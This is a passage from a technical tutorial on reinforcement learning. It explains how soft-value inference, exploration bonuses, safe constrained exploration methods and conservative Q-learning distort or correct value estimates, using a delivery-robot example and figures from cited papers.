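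If each action has a certain outcome, this reproduces the soft value with $\alpha = 1$. If outcomes are uncertain, the calculation gives

$$Q(s,a) = r + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

where an ordinary critic would use the average of $V(s')$. The inference assumes that things went well and concludes that the agent was lucky as well as skilful. One very good outcome can therefore outweigh likely and terrible ones.

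For the delivery robot's wet floor, which is truly worth 4, the formula gives

$$\log\left(0.9e^{10} + 0.1e^{-50}\right) \approx 10 + \log 0.9 = 9.9.$$

The robot would then prefer the wet floor to the dry detour, which is worth 5. It would prefer the wet floor even if it fell 99 times in 100, since $10 + \log 0.01$ is still 5.4. Making the fall more severe would not change the result. Lowering the temperature reduces the other distortions in this section but makes this one slightly worse. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the original wet floor is worth 9.99.

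Levine describes how to repair this by holding the outcome probabilities fixed and inferring only the actions. This restores the ordinary average over next states, and SAC uses this version. Its soft values can still favour a doomed state, but SAC does not compute the value of a dangerous gamble as if the agent could choose to win it.

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) point out that even the repaired version's "probability of being optimal" bears no general relation to the agent's uncertainty. In their example, one action always earns 1, many others earn slightly less, and one unknown action either always earns 2 or always earns −2. If the agent will face this choice often enough, it should try the unknown action once. But because that action's expected reward is 0, an agent with 100 actions and a temperature of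 1 picks it only about once in 270 attempts.

The entropy bonus has the same limitation. The delivery robot would earn the same bonus at a junction it had crossed a thousand times as at one it had never seen, if its value estimates were the same at both. A novelty reward, by contrast, would shrink with each visit.

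## Exploration bonuses and optimism about the unfamiliar

The simplest reward for novelty depends on a count. The agent records how many times it has taken each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, and receives a bonus of

$$b(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where the designer chooses $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10, the bonus is 10 on the first visit, 5 on the fourth and 1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics: the error in an average of $N$ noisy observations typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. An estimate plus a large enough multiple of this error is an upper confidence bound, which the true value is unlikely to exceed. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the bonus to algorithms from 2008 that used it to keep value estimates optimistic.

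A robot with a camera almost never records the same image twice, so counting doesn't work. Many methods instead train a network to predict something about each observation and use the prediction error as the bonus, because errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar observations.

Both kinds of bonus raise the value estimates of unfamiliar actions. Caron and colleagues also show that a weighted bonus works like a constraint. The agent maximizes reward while meeting a minimum amount of exploration, much as a Lagrange multiplier keeps its cost below a maximum.

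### Why optimism finds good policies

Suppose an agent never underestimates an action's value and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If that action turns out about as good as estimated, no alternative can be much better, because no alternative has a higher estimate or a true value above its own estimate. If the action turns out worse, the agent lowers its estimate. Each bad choice therefore reduces the agent's ignorance, which limits the number of bad choices.

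Random exploration can take far longer. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) uses a test environment called Deepsea, a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step. On a 50-by-50 grid, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ episodes.

In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) proved that an optimistic agent does noticeably worse than the best policy on only a limited number of steps, and that this number grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also tested the agent in a 50-by-50 maze with penalties on a fifth of the squares. It learned a policy within 1% of the best in all 20 runs, while an agent that moved at random a fifth of the time never did.

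The proof limits the number of bad steps but not the harm they cause, and the limit is very loose. For a problem with six states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it allows about $6 \times 10^{16}$ steps on which the agent is more than 0.1 below the best value (at 95% confidence). In practice the agent learned a six-state task well within 5,000 steps, but a designer could not use the theorem to promise few accidents.

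### A route that crashes one time in five

Suppose the delivery robot has a familiar route worth 5. An unfamiliar route is also worth 5 without a crash, but one trip in five ends in a crash that reduces the trip's value by 10, so the route's true value is $5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 3$. The robot adds a bonus of $10/\sqrt{N}$ to the unfamiliar route, while the familiar route's bonus has shrunk to almost zero. Even if the robot correctly estimates the unfamiliar route's value as 3, it will prefer that route until the bonus falls to 2. That takes about 25 visits, with 5 expected crashes.

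If the crash has probability $p$ and cost $C$, the routes differ by $pC$ and the expected number of crashes is

$$p\left(\frac{\beta}{pC}\right)^2 = \frac{\beta^2}{pC^2}.$$

Since $p$ is in the denominator, a lower crash risk leads to *more* crashes in total. If the risk is 2%, the routes differ by only 0.2, so the robot makes 2,500 visits and crashes about 50 times. At the original risk, doubling the penalty for a crash reduces the expected number of crashes from 5 to 1.25.

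A bonus of $10/N$ would end the exploration after about 5 visits and one expected crash. But the bonus must shrink more slowly than $1/N$ to guarantee that the agent finds the best policy, as Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021). That guarantee therefore requires accepting some of the crashes.

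After four visits, the bonus raises the robot's estimate for the unfamiliar route to 8, more than the route is worth even on a good trip. A separate cost critic need not have this error, because its training target contains no bonus. The visits also give the critic more data, which reduces the standard error of a crash-rate estimate from 0.4 after one visit to 0.08 after 25.

The bonus does change how heavily the agent must weigh cost. Suppose each crash now has a cost of 1 and no longer reduces the reward, so the two routes earn the same. To keep the robot off the unfamiliar route, the Lagrange multiplier must exceed $5b$, which is 50 on the first visit and 10 on the 25th. A multiplier that starts at zero and rises slowly will be too low at first, when the robot has the least experience of the danger.

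### How a bonus spreads and lingers

Most methods add the bonus to the reward, so it enters the critic's target:

$$r + b(s,a) + \gamma Q(s',a').$$

Bootstrapping carries the bonus $b$ back to earlier states, adding $\gamma^k b$ to the value of a state $k$ steps earlier. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a bonus of 10 behind an unfamiliar door adds about 7.3 to the value of a position three steps away. This is useful because it draws the agent through familiar places towards unfamiliar ones.

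When the novelty has gone, however, the earlier estimate stays high until the agent updates it. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the excess, so it takes 13 updates to bring 7.3 below 2, even if the bonus is already zero. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) lists this persistence among the main weaknesses of added bonuses and warns that it leads agents to explore too much and can leave them moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

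Stored experience makes the problem worse. Methods that replay old transitions usually calculate the bonus when the agent first makes a transition and save it with the reward. If the robot learns the value of the unfamiliar route by averaging everything it has received there, the average bonus after $N$ visits is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{k}} \approx \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{N}},$$

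about twice the current bonus. The robot then prefers the dangerous route for about 85 visits instead of 25, with 17 expected crashes instead of 5. Some recent methods still store bonuses this way. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which has a system called Jev rate the novelty of each experience, saves the rating for replay and acknowledges that such bonuses may change which policy is best.

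In 2021, Whitney and colleagues showed how long the bias can last. They gave agents 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. Double DQN without a bonus quickly learned the best policy from this data. With a bonus, the agent kept exploring, and its learned policy remained worse. They also cited a comparison across the Atari games in which no bonus method did better than taking occasional random actions. They concluded that bonuses work badly when the agent has few samples, because a practical training run ends before the bonus has faded.

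### Agents that dance with skulls

Bonuses have worked much better in a few games where rewards are very rare. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used bonus based on prediction error. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

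Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept approaching dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall! too. They tentatively suggest that the bonus stays high in dangerous states because these states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them compared with safer states.

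This explanation fits what they recorded during one episode, when the bonus peaked as the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. But they offered it as a possibility and did not test it. Repeated jumps over the same skull should eventually make it familiar, but the method divides the bonus by a running measure of its spread, so small differences in novelty could still influence the agent after most of the novelty has gone.

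Another design choice probably encouraged the behaviour. In ordinary training, the sum of future rewards stops when the agent loses a game. Burda and colleagues kept this rule for points but let the sum of future bonuses continue into the next game. They argued that an agent attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room would otherwise become too averse to risk, since losing only means having to play back to the same place. Agents trained on bonuses alone found more rooms under this rule. The rule is reasonable in a simulator, which can restart a lost game, but a robot trained this way would treat a wrecked motor as a short delay in its exploration.

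The agent may not have underestimated the danger. It estimated the value of points and bonuses separately, so the points estimate could have been accurate while the bonus estimate drew it to the skull. Someone who checked only the points estimate might find no error, even though the agent seeks out hazards.

### Bonuses for randomness that the agent already understands

A prediction can also fail because the outcome is random, however much data the agent has. In the standard thought experiment, an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict its next observation would keep watching a television showing static. Burda and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having their network predict a fixed, deterministic function of the present observation. When they instead based the bonus on errors in predicting the next observation, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge scored 400 on average and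 ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict with certainty which room it would be in.

Crashes are also random, so experience can't make the outcome of a trip predictable. Suppose the delivery robot already knows the crash rate and receives a bonus equal to $w$ times the surprise of each outcome, $-\log P(\text{outcome})$. A crash earns a bonus of $1.61w$ and a safe trip earns $0.22w$, so the unfamiliar route earns an average bonus of $0.5w$ per trip, while a route with no uncertainty earns none. If $w$ is above 4, the bonus outweighs the difference of 2 between the routes, and the robot will take the unfamiliar route forever despite the crashes.

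*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which such bonuses lead the agent to ignore a warning system. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off the display. In play mode, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours when the agent presses buttons. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it can learn nothing from them.

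With a bonus for surprising observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. A count bonus has the same effect if the agent sums its bonuses over at least 64 steps. Rewarding empowerment, the influence an agent's actions have on what it observes later, also has this effect because the buttons change the digits. An agent that inspects loses no information about the machine by giving up the display, since it could generate equivalent random digits itself. An agent that skips the inspection can never fully recover the answer it would have given, because an alarm that has been silent so far might still ring.

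How much this matters depends on the agent's prior beliefs. Viteri and colleagues judge the evidence by the worst possible world, where the alarm rings later than the agent has waited. Under their prior for rewards based on beliefs, each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, an agent in play mode would be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. The example is more worrying for hazards that can stay hidden for a long time. It concerns the policies that these bonuses make optimal, so an agent that is still learning may behave differently.

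A bonus for information gained about the environment is a natural alternative. Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how the environment works. For the robot, this bonus would fade as its estimate of the crash rate settled, although it would still need to crash a few times before that happened. Viteri and colleagues show that even this bonus can favour the wrong policy if the agent discounts later information. They also show that the undiscounted total always rewards a real improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability.

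### Which errors experience corrects

An agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but its underestimates can last because it avoids the options it underrates, as in the small test environment of Lan and colleagues. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it can occur even when the agent does not avoid those options completely.

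In his example, a learner samples an option whose true average is 0 and whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. After two samples, the learner takes ten more if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an average below zero, because one new sample dilutes an unlucky start much less than ten dilute a lucky one. If the learner stops sampling after a bad start, the same formula gives a bias of −0.235.

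Denrell proves that the bias is always negative when a better first impression leads to a larger sample, and positive when it leads to a smaller one. An agent that avoids costly actions takes fewer samples when the estimated cost is high, so its cost estimates end up too high on average. This is a pessimistic bias for both reward and cost. It works against the selection effect that makes the chosen action's cost look too low, because it mainly affects the actions the agent has given up. (A learner who starts from a correct prior and updates it by Bayes' rule has no bias on average, but under normal distributions most such learners still end up too pessimistic.)

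Suppose a good trip on the robot's unfamiliar route is worth 8 instead of 5. With the same crash risk, the route is worth 6, which is better than the familiar one. But one robot in five crashes on its first trip and records a value of −2. Without a bonus, it never goes back. With $\beta = 10$, it goes back because $-2 + 10$ is more than 5, so the bonus can correct an error that would otherwise persist.

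An agent must have accidents to correct an overly optimistic estimate of risk, so correction is slow when accidents are rare. If the crash risk is 2% per trip, 36% of robots will make 50 trips without a crash, and each trip will seem to confirm that the route is safe. A robot destroyed in its first crash cannot use what it has learned.

### Keeping the bonus out of the value

One remedy is to learn the value of future rewards and the value of future bonuses separately, and combine them only when choosing an action. Szita and Lőrincz did this in their optimistic agent, and Morere and Ramos developed it into a general framework. The agent learns $Q$ from rewards alone and $U$ from bonuses alone, each with its own Bellman equation, and takes the action with the highest

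$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a).$$

Setting $\kappa$ to zero ends the exploration immediately. With a single critic, lowering the weight on the bonus affects only future rewards and leaves the old bonuses in the estimates. The split also makes the estimates easier to interpret. For the two routes, $Q$ would be 5 and 3 throughout, and only $U$ would show why the robot kept choosing the worse route.

In this framework, though, $Q$ still describes an agent that explores. If exploration leads the agent into accidents later in an episode, $Q$ counts their cost in the value of earlier actions. Whitney and colleagues went further and trained two policies, one on task reward alone and one on bonuses alone. During training the agent favours actions that both policies rate highly, and at test time it uses only the task policy. They also recalculate the bonus each time they update the exploration policy,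 so old transitions no longer carry first-visit bonuses. On tasks with frequent rewards, their method learned as fast as an agent with no bonus, and on tasks with rare rewards it needed several times less data. (*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies a similar separation to language models.)

Having two critics does not by itself improve exploration. Burda and colleagues compared separate value estimates with a single combined one and found no benefit from separating them when both reward sums stopped at the end of a game. With either design, the agent still makes the risky visits during training.

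Wahab and colleagues address another weakness. A bonus added to the reward can raise an action's value only after the agent has tried it, so it gives the agent no direct reason to try something for the first time. Their method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), calculates a bonus for an action before the agent has ever taken it. It starts with a set of fixed random networks $f_i$ and gives each one an artificial reward,

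$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a').$$

When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, everything cancels except the first term. The correct value of the stream is therefore exactly $f_i(s,a)$, which the method already knows. It trains a second network, $\hat f_i$, to learn this value by bootstrapping, as an ordinary critic would, and uses the largest error as the bonus:

$$b(s,a) = \max_i \left|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\right|.$$

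The error is large for actions unlike any the agent has tried. Because the second network learns by bootstrapping, the error also stays large for actions that lead to poorly known states. The agent adds a multiple of $b$ to its value estimates when choosing an action, but the main critic's target contains only the task reward.

In Deepsea without rewards, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states of the largest grid within 10,000 episodes. Random network distillation slowed early in finding new states and missed many. VBE also learned fastest in Puddle World, where the agent has to get past puddles with large penalties. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it did about as well as the other bonus methods. Wahab and colleagues caution that $b$ may not give a valid upper confidence bound. VBE's main strength is also a safety drawback, because it directs the agent towards actions whose dangers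 the agent has never observed.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In a constrained problem, the agent can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It looks for the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. MICE also biases its cost estimates upward, by adding extra cost near remembered accidents.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that early in training there may be no policy that satisfies the pessimistic constraint. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.25 crashes per trip and the unfamiliar route's true rate is 0.2, so the route is within the limit. If the robot requires its estimate plus two standard errors to be below the limit, it needs data from about 256 trips on the route, including about 51 crashes, before it may take the route. Since the robot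 can't collect this data by taking the route itself, the data has to come from another source.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, learned from earlier data or in a simulator. Their agent, SOOPER, explores freely in a learned model of the environment, with extra reward for visiting what the model does not know. In the real environment it follows its new policy only while

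$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\, \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $\hat Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. Otherwise it switches. If the model's stated uncertainty covers the truth everywhere, the agent stays within its expected cost limit in every training episode with high probability. The proof also needs the cautious policy to be safe under every model consistent with the initial data, so it moves much of the safety problem to whoever supplies that policy.

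Designers can also accept some safety violations in return for faster learning. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) analyses an agent that uses optimistic safety thresholds and proves that the agent's total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but the total may keep rising.

### Exploring with a lower bound on cost

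Two recent methods deliberately explore with low estimates of cost, because pessimistic errors tend to persist. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always has a cost of 4. The agent's average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes must not exceed 5, which rules out the short path. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, an existing risk-averse method, Worst-Case SAC, found the long path in only 30% of runs. In some runs the agent took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one.

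Their method, ORAC, keeps the learned policy risk-averse but collects data with a separate exploration policy. This policy shifts each action towards a higher value of

$$\hat Q_r^{\text{upper}} - \tilde\lambda\, \hat Q_c^{\text{lower}}, \qquad \tilde\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \hat Q_c^{\text{lower}} - d\right).$$

The upper bound on reward is the average of the reward critics plus a multiple of their disagreement, and the lower bound on cost is the average of the cost critics' tail estimates minus a multiple of their disagreement. Using the lower bound instead of the average reduces the penalty in two ways, because it lowers both the cost estimate and the weight that multiplies it. Suppose the limit is 10, the multiplier is 5, and the average cost estimate is 12. Subtracting a disagreement of 3 gives a lower bound of 9, which reduces the weight from 7 to 4 and the penalty from 84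 (7 × 12) to 36 (4 × 9).

When the guard was present 10% of the time, ORAC found the long path in 80% of runs. At 15%, ORAC found it in all runs, compared with 60% for Worst-Case SAC. In two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, ORAC's final policies had costs similar to or lower than those of Worst-Case SAC. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for safety at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

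Li, Kooij and Spaan tried to control the accidents during exploration as well. Their method, COX-Q, also uses a lower bound on cost, but only to choose the direction in which to shift an action. When the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent follows the upper bound on reward alone. When the cost is above the limit, the agent follows the usual combination of reward and penalty, unless that direction would lower the reward bound or raise the cost bound. In that case, it uses the closest direction that does neither.

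The length of the shift depends on the critics' average cost estimate, $\bar Q_c$, with no optimistic adjustment. If $g$ is the rate at which this estimate rises along the chosen direction, the length is

$$h = \begin{cases} h_{\max} & \text{if } g < 0,\\[2pt] \min\left(h_{\max},\ \dfrac{d - \bar Q_c}{g}\right) & \text{if } g > 0 \text{ and } \bar Q_c \le d,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

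The agent takes the longest shift allowed if it lowers the estimated cost, and otherwise stops where the estimate reaches the limit $d$. If the limit is 10 and the estimate starts at 8 and rises by 4 per unit of shift, the agent stops at 0.5. If the true cost was 9 before the shift, it is now 11. Whenever the agent stops at the limit, a cost critic that is too low by $u$ leads to a true cost of about $d + u$. A faulty critic causes the same error through the Lagrange multiplier. Li, Kooij and Spaan say that their exploration rule assumes accurate value estimates, particularly for cost, and does not control the cost of data collection effectively when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

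COX-Q has two safeguards against this. One adjusts $h_{\max}$ using the costs the agent has recently incurred, so it does not depend on the critic. (The printed formula would lengthen the shift when costs are too high, apparently because of a sign error.) The other raises the critics' estimates by discarding the lowest of their pooled cost predictions before averaging. If the predictions are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, dropping the lowest raises the average from 6 to 7. This has no effect if all the critics predict a cost of zero. Li, Kooij and Spaan left this step out of their navigation tasks because it slowed learning when rewards and costs were rare. They used an average of the higher cost predictions instead.

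In running tasks with a speed limit, optimistic exploration raised the cost incurred during training under both methods, but COX-Q kept it within the cost limit. In the navigation tasks, the exploration rule made little difference, partly because reward and cost conflicted on fewer than 10% of early steps.

The simulated traffic tests give the clearest comparison, since Li, Kooij and Spaan gave ORAC the same type of critics as COX-Q. They again used one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes. The cost limit was close to zero, so the estimated cost was always above it and the rule allowed only shifts that lowered the estimate.

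| Scenario | Test collisions, ORAC | Test collisions, COX-Q | Test timeouts, ORAC | Test timeouts, COX-Q | Unsafe events in training, ORAC | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 28 | 21 | 86 | 5 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| Overtaking | 97 | 99 | 887 | 0 | 3,215 | 1,665 |

COX-Q cut unsafe events in training by roughly half or more, and it had a similar number of collisions in testing or fewer. In overtaking, ORAC had few collisions partly because the car failed to reach its goal in time in 887 episodes.

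CAL, which explores without optimism, had 119 to 384 fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios. In testing, COX-Q had 11 to 87 fewer collisions than CAL per 2,000 episodes. Optimistic exploration may explain both results, since it is expected to cause more accidents in training and fewer afterwards, but the two methods also use different critics. The traffic tests did not include a run with COX-Q's critics and no optimistic exploration, which would have separated the effect of exploration from that of the critics.

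Both methods also rely on disagreement between critics to indicate where the agent lacks data. Li, Kooij and Spaan warn that pooling predictions, as COX-Q does, may make the critics too similar on actions unlike those in the data. The upper and lower bounds would then be close together even where the agent has almost no experience.

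## Conservative Q-learning and pessimism about reward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, so it cannot correct an overrated action by trying it during training. Its critic must still estimate the value of actions that nobody took in the data, and its policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimate. The main remedy is pessimism about reward, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) is its best-known form.

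### Errors that no new data correct

Suppose operators have driven the delivery robot on 100 trips, taking the dry detour on 80 and the wet floor on 20. The critic values these routes correctly, at 5 and 4. Nobody has used the loading ramp, but the critic, a neural network, still gives it a value, say 8. The policy then chooses the ramp, and bootstrapping gives the junction one step earlier a value of $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$ instead of $0.8 \times 5 = 4$.

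If the robot could keep collecting data, it would try the ramp and its maximization bias would shrink. Offline, ten times as many trips of the same kind would make the other two estimates more accurate but leave the ramp's estimate at 8. If there are many untried actions, the policy will pick the one whose value the network overestimates most. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), an early paper on this extrapolation error, proposed training a second network to suggest actions likely to occur in the data and choosing only among those.

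Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much worse an agent learns when it doesn't choose its own actions. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari games. In each pair, the active agent played and learned as usual, while the passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but never chose an action. The passive agent generally failed to learn well, even though the same data were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew as training went on.

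When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem and that the main cause is the network's poor generalization to actions that are rare in the data. The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions. Storing more experience mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

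### The three terms of the CQL objective

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic's training loss and left the policy free. In the version they analyse most closely, the critic minimizes

$$\omega\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right],$$

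where $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the usual Bellman target. (Most papers write the weight $\omega$ as $\alpha$, which here stands for the temperature.) The first term lowers the values of actions the policy prefers, in states that occur in the data. The second raises the values of actions people actually took there. The third keeps the values close to their targets. If the policy acts exactly as the data do, the first two terms cancel.

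Only the first term affects the ramp's value, because no recorded trip used the ramp. Each update lowers that value, and nothing in the loss raises it. As the value drops, the policy chooses the ramp less often, so later updates lower it by less. A common variant replaces the first term with the soft maximum $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which lowers the highest value most. With values of 5, 4 and 8, where 8 is the ramp's, about 94% of this term's gradient applies to the ramp.

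If the critic is a table, this loss has no minimum for an action with no data, so the action's estimated value could keep falling forever. In a network, shared weights and limited training usually stop the fall, but the final value contains little information about the ramp.

For actions that do occur in the data, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \omega\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

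where $\pi_D(a|s)$ is the action's share of the data in that state. Take a policy that chooses evenly between the detour and the wet floor, with $\omega = 1$. The detour makes up 80% of the data, so its value *rises* from 5 to 5.375. The wet floor makes up 20%, so its value falls from 4 to 2.5.

### What the theorem bounds

The even policy is really worth 4.5, and the critic puts it at about 3.94. So the critic underrates the policy while overrating one of its two actions. The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers only the policy's value:

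$$\hat V_\pi(s) \le V_\pi(s) - \omega P(s) + E(s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the discounted sum of $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\pi(a|s)/\pi_D(a|s) - 1\right)$ over the states the policy goes on to visit. This quantity is 0 if the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.56. If it were 0.56 in every state of an endless task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic would undervalue the policy by 56. $E(s)$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as the dataset grows.

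The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the policy's expected value if $\omega P(s)$ exceeds $E(s)$. The bound holds with high probability for states in the dataset. The proof assumes that every action appears there and that the critic can represent the values exactly, though the paper extends the result to linear critics and some idealized networks. As the policy approaches the behaviour in the data, $P(s)$ goes to zero but the sampling error does not, so the weight needed for the guarantee grows without limit. A further theorem covers policies that change during training, provided they change slowly.

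The theorem does not guarantee that each action's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, as Rawat also stresses. Removing the term that raises values gives a lower bound for every state-action pair if $\omega$ is large enough, but it makes the estimates lower than necessary.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues compared policies' predicted values with their actual returns on three datasets for the simulated robot Hopper. The table shows the predicted value minus the return, averaged over states.

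| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

Taking the lower of two critics, which works reasonably well when the agent can collect new data, did not help here. CQL's errors were small by comparison and all pessimistic. Its scores also improved most on datasets that combined good and bad behaviour. On a Walker2d dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 91.1, while the best of the five other methods scored 2.7. An expert scores about 100 on this scale.

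Later theory has narrowed, but not closed, the gap between how CQL is used and what has been proved about it. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that the pessimistic algorithms with the strongest proofs minimize value only over estimates that fit the data well. CQL has no such restriction, so its penalty can push values far from those that fit the data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a guarantee for a form of CQL. The guarantee requires a class of critics that contains the optimal values and the result of applying a Bellman update to any critic in the class, which is hard to verify for a large network.

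### Subtracting uncertainty

CQL belongs to a wider family of methods that act on

$$\hat Q(s,a) - k\,U(s,a),$$

where $U$ measures uncertainty and $k$ sets the degree of pessimism. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) observes that this penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. If each action is counted, $U$ can be $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $k = 10$ and the original 100 trips, the detour's value falls from 5 to 3.9 and the wet floor's from 4 to 1.8. The ramp has a count of zero, so its penalty is infinite.

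Suppose the adjusted value never exceeds the true one, and the agent takes the action with the highest adjusted value. That action's true value is at least its adjusted value, which is at least the adjusted value of the truly best action. The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it underrated the best action. Its errors about other actions don't affect this limit. An agent that uses plain estimates lacks this protection, because one large overestimate of any action can mislead it.

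*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends the argument to tasks with many steps. A suitably pessimistic agent that learns from $n$ transitions falls short of a good policy $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ell}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\ell$ grows slowly with the number of critics and policies under consideration. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ takes an action in a state and how often the data show it. If a good policy spends 10% of its steps in a doorway that supplies only 1% of the data, $C$ is at least 10, and the guarantee needs ten times as much data as it would with a perfect match.

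So with pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy well. That policy need not be the best one, since the bound holds for any policy the data cover well. Without pessimism, the same kind of proof requires the data to cover every policy the agent might choose. In a tree of 20 successive two-way choices, the coefficient would then exceed a million whatever the dataset. Even with pessimism, $C$ is infinite for every good policy if the data omit something that all of them have to do. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

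### When the penalty is unreliable

All of this assumes that the adjusted value is below the true one. Counts supply a suitable penalty for a table, and a formula supplies one for a critic that is linear in known features. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that no comparable formula exists for deep networks. A common shortcut treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of features, but then the adjusted value is no longer guaranteed to be below the true one.

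The other common measure is disagreement between critics. Taking the lower of two estimates also penalizes this disagreement. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use half the gap between two critics' estimates to shift actions towards places where the two agree, and report better results when they add this to two existing methods. But if two critics with similar errors value the ramp at 8 and 9, taking the lower estimate gives 8, which is still higher than the value of the detour.

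Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates can fail badly. In the 2020 measurements on Hopper, the lowest estimate from 20 critics was still thousands too high. On the medium dataset, the lowest of ten was too high by about 1.1 trillion, which was worse than the 438 million for four. Kumar and colleagues argued that offline learning needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than these techniques, borrowed from exploration, could provide. CQL avoids estimating uncertainty, but it applies a penalty that depends on what was common in the data and that remains however much data there is.

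### An unsupported action may be the safe one

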